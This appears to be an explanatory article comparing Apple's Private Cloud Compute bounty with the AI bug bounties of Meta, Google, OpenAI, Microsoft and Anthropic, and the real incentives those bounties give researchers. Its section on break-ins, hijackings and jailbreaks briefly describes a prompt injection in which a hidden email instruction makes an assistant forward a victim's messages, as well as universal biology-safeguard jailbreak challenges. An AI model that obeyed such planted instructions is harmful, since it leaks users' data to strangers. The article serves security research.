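Apple's $1,000,000 reward for PCC is more than three times the highest reward that Meta, Google, OpenAI or Microsoft publishes for an attack on an AI service. It is half of what Apple now offers for the most serious attack on an iPhone, although the two amounts were equal when Apple added PCC to the bounty.

### PCC and the iPhone

Apple said in 2024 that PCC's rewards were comparable to those for iOS because PCC extends the security of Apple's devices into the cloud. PCC's three highest rewards match the amounts Apple offered under its old iPhone rates: up to $1 million for a remote attack that needed no action from the phone's owner, $250,000 if the owner had to click something, and $150,000 for an attack that began inside a malicious app.

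In October 2025 Apple announced new iPhone rates, which took effect that November. The reward for a remote attack that requires no click from the user doubled to $2 million, and the reward for a one-click attack rose to $1 million. The reward for a wireless attack from nearby rose from $250,000 to $1 million. Apple now offers $500,000 for getting data out of a locked phone, up from $250,000, and the same for an attack from a malicious app that gains deep control of the system. With bonuses for beta software and Lockdown Mode, the top award can exceed $5 million. Apple did not mention PCC in the announcement, and PCC rates did not change.

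How PCC's top payout compares with Apple's iPhone bounties depends on the iPhone attack chosen. Apple offers $1 million for a browser attack that ends in unsigned code execution with arbitrary entitlements, and PCC's top tier pays the same amount for a result defined in almost the same words. But the browser attack needs a victim who opens a malicious web page, whereas an attacker on PCC only has to send a request. In that respect, PCC's top tier is closer to the iPhone attack for which Apple offers $2 million.

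Apple offers $250,000 for a remote attack that steals data from PCC, half of what it offers for data from a locked phone. That gap is easier to defend because a phone may hold years of messages and photographs, while a PCC node should hold only the requests it is answering.

Apple said it raised rewards because of mercenary spyware, expensive attack software historically associated with governments. It said these were the only system-level attacks on iOS it had seen in real use, and that it was lowering rewards for routes that real attackers seldom take. No real attack on PCC is publicly known, so by that reasoning Apple might have cut PCC's rewards, and leaving them unchanged looks less like neglect.

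In the overhaul, Apple also offered $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage service, although nobody had yet demonstrated such access. This may be a better benchmark for PCC than any phone attack because it also involves breaking into an online service, and the reward equals PCC's top reward. Like Apple, Google offers more than this for phone attacks, and its highest Android reward rose to $1.5 million in 2026, according to Paganini's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

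### The closest counterparts

Private Processing is Meta's nearest equivalent to PCC. It handles WhatsApp users' data for AI features inside trusted execution environments, which hardware isolates from the rest of the server. Like PCC, it relies on attestation and public transparency records.

Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* lists rewards of up to $300,000 for running code in the protected environment, gaining extra privileges or escaping to the host machine, and up to $150,000 for leaking user data. These limits apply to attacks from outside. If an attack works only from inside, the limit for running code, gaining privileges or leaking data falls to $50,000.

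Apple offers over three times as much as Meta for remote code execution but only two-thirds more for remote data theft. The difference is also large for attacks that need a position inside the network. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000 for a flaw of this kind, which would probably have earned at most $50,000 under Meta's rates.

Meta offers a higher maximum reward for one kind of attack, bypassing code attestation. It treats this as a form of code execution, so an outsider who managed it could earn up to $300,000, while Apple's only named reward for unattested code is $100,000. Meta also asks for reports of forged attestations, corrupted transparency logs and ways to turn on AI features for people who haven't agreed to them. Apple names none of these, though it could pay for them at its discretion.

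Far fewer people can try for Meta's rewards than for Apple's, because Meta restricts testing of Private Processing to researchers it invites, while anyone with a suitable Mac can download PCC's software. Meta gives the researchers it invites set-up guides and vetted test material.

Google's counterpart is Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on sensitive data. Google makes nearly the same promise as Apple does for PCC, that not even Google can access what the user sends. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) said Google would extend its bounty to the system but gave no amount or date, and Google does not appear to have added a dedicated reward since. Google intends its general bounty to cover any of its web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data, so a serious flaw in Private AI Compute might already qualify. But researchers have less to work with than they do with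 PCC, because at launch Google published fingerprints of the server programs and left wider inspection of the programs to later releases.

Google now also offers $250,000 for research that demonstrates full administrative control in its cloud, as Arghire reported in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (2026). Some PCC workloads now run there, and it is unclear whether Apple would pay for flaws in the layers it does not own. A researcher who found a flaw in Google's layer might be able to claim from Google instead, though an attack that breached only PCC's isolated machines might not count as full administrative control.

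### Break-ins, hijacked models and jailbreaks

Most other AI bounties pay for work that has little in common with attacking PCC. A break-in compromises a company's servers or its users' data, as at any online service. A hijacking works through the model. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email so that an AI assistant reading it forwards the victim's other messages to a stranger. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, such as help with a biological weapon, and need not expose anyone's account or data.

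OpenAI runs separate bounty programmes, and its security bounty covers break-ins. According to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if OpenAI considers it exceptional. Bonuses for well-documented reports and loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

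The safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers hijackings, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some in private programmes. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. In the version of the challenge described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, one prompt had to get the model to answer all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Participants apply for admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

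Anthropic also handles security flaws and jailbreaks separately. As of May 2026, its public security bounty covered flaws in its infrastructure and code, excluded jailbreaks, and listed no maximum payout. It also excluded physical break-ins and compromises involving an insider, so it had no counterpart to PCC's rewards for attacks from a privileged network position. In a 2025 programme, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released publicly. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the safeguard as an updated version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks.

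Google launched a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025. The highest base reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers for report quality, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reports that the top base rate is for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data. Google asks people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this feedback records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need.

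Microsoft's payouts for flaws in its Copilot assistant depend on the type and severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for code injection but at most $8,000 for manipulating the model's inference. Problems with content and prompt injections that affect only the attacker normally earn nothing.

| Target | Result required | Published maximum | Amount last confirmed |
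|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC | Remote code execution with any entitlements | $1,000,000 | October 2026 |
| Apple iPhone | Remote control of the kernel with no user action | $2,000,000, or over $5 million with bonuses | October 2026 |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Code execution, extra privileges or escape to the host, from outside | $300,000 before bonuses | May 2026 |
| Google Private AI Compute | Not specified | None published | November 2025 |
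| Google Cloud | Full administrative control | $250,000 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| Anthropic security bounty | Flaw in infrastructure or code | None published | May 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Critical flaw such as code injection | $30,000 | April 2026 |
| Google AI products | Attack that changes a victim's account or data | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | October 2025 |
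| OpenAI safety bounty | AI-specific abuse, such as hijacking a victim's agent | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreak of the biology safeguards | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 | 2025 |

Ranking these amounts would mean very little because the bounties cover different kinds of work and different harms. OpenAI's biology reward is larger than Microsoft's reward for code injection in Copilot, but this doesn't establish that the jailbreak is harder or that Microsoft cares less. Someone can write a universal jailbreak without reading any code, while a PCC researcher may spend months reverse-engineering compiled code. A break-in hurts the service's users, but a jailbreak that yields weapons advice could hurt people who have never used the service.

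Companies also expect different numbers of valid reports. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's biology challenge reserved its full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so OpenAI knew roughly what it could owe. A company that pays for every serious flaw in a large set of web products can't cap its costs as easily, so it may keep individual rewards lower.

Companies differ on whether their stated maximum includes bonuses. OpenAI's maximum of $172,000 includes them. Meta says bonuses can add up to 30% to its $300,000 maximum, which would bring it to $390,000.

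### What would each company pay for a stranger's prompt?

The comparison is fairer if it covers a single event, such as an outsider finding a way to read the prompts another person sends to an AI service.

A remote attack that only gets a prompt out of PCC's trust boundary can earn $250,000 from Apple. Meta would pay up to $150,000 for the equivalent leak from Private Processing if it had invited the researcher.

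If an outsider could obtain another user's prompts from OpenAI, the company's rules would determine which bounty programme covered the flaw, but not the exact reward. A flaw that let the outsider reach data beyond their permissions would belong in the security bounty. The base reward could be up to $30,000 if OpenAI rated the flaw critical, and up to $100,000 if it also found it exceptional. If the outsider got the prompts by hijacking the victim's agent, the report would fit the safety bounty, which has a $7,500 limit. The maximum reward is therefore at least four times higher under the security bounty, even though the victim loses the same text in both cases.

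Google's AI bounty offers $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, before multipliers, according to SecurityWeek. That rate is for its AI products in general, and Google has given no figure for Private AI Compute. Microsoft would pay up to $12,000 if it classed the Copilot flaw as information disclosure. It might pay $20,000 if faulty access control caused the same leak, because a report that fits several categories gets the highest single award. Anthropic's security bounty would probably cover the flaw, but its policy gives no basis for estimating the payout. The biology and jailbreak bounties would pay nothing, since reading someone's prompts doesn't defeat a content safeguard.

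The maximum published payout for a direct leak of this kind ranges from $12,000 at Microsoft to $250,000 at Apple, roughly a twentyfold difference. The difference probably reflects Apple's privacy promise, which a working remote attack would break. Meta makes a similar promise for Private Processing, and its maximum is the next highest. Harm to the victim probably does not explain the difference, because chatbots often keep a user's past conversations, so a flaw in one could expose far more text than a PCC node should ever hold.

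### Why the maximum is a poor measure of incentive

Researchers choose targets partly by what they expect to earn, which depends on their odds of success as well as the maximum payout. For example, a hypothetical researcher might have a 1% chance of winning PCC's $1,000,000 reward and a 60% chance of winning $20,000 for a flaw in an ordinary chatbot. On average, the PCC attempt is worth $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000) and the chatbot attempt $12,000 (0.6 × $20,000). The chatbot is the better choice even if both take the same time, and attacking PCC would probably take much longer. Someone who depends on bounties for a living would also have to accept a 99% chance of earning nothing from the PCC attempt.

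The lower tiers can reverse this result, even when they add less on average than the million-dollar tier. If the same hypothetical work on PCC also carried a separate 5% chance of finding a flaw that pays $150,000, it would be worth another $7,500, for a total of $17,500, and PCC would be the better bet on average. These odds are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because people who look for a flaw and fail seldom report it.

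In November 2026, OpenAI raised the incentive for researchers without raising its headline reward. According to Pogorelec, the maximum base reward for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000, the limit OpenAI had set in *Security on the path to AGI* in 2025. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Most researchers are more likely to find one of these flaws than an exceptional one.

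Actual payments, where companies publish them, tend to be far below the maximum. OpenAI offered up to $20,000 when it opened its bounty in April 2023. By the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, researchers had found 14 flaws and the average payment was $1,287.50, though most payments were between $200 and $300.

Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid a little over $2.3 million, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). That is an average of about $230 per report. Meta's minimum payment is $500, so if the same minimum applied in 2024, Meta must have paid nothing for more than half of the reports.

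Average payouts per researcher look better because they leave out everyone who was never paid. Apple awarded over $35 million to more than 800 people between 2020 and October 2025, an average of around $44,000 each. Several single reports earned $500,000, so the typical researcher probably received much less than the average. Apple did not give a separate total for PCC. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025 alone, or about $24,000 each.

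Microsoft paid a record $20 million in bounties to 562 researchers in its latest annual period, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. The year before, it paid $17 million to 344. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000 even though the total rose.

Google is the only one of these companies with useful published figures for AI flaws. By October 2025 it had paid over $430,000 for them, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. It paid more than $400,000 at an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo that April. If the total includes that event, nearly all of it went to invited researchers for a few days' work. The event produced just over 70 reports, at roughly $5,700 each. Google paid about $12,300 per report at a similar event for its cloud services two months later.
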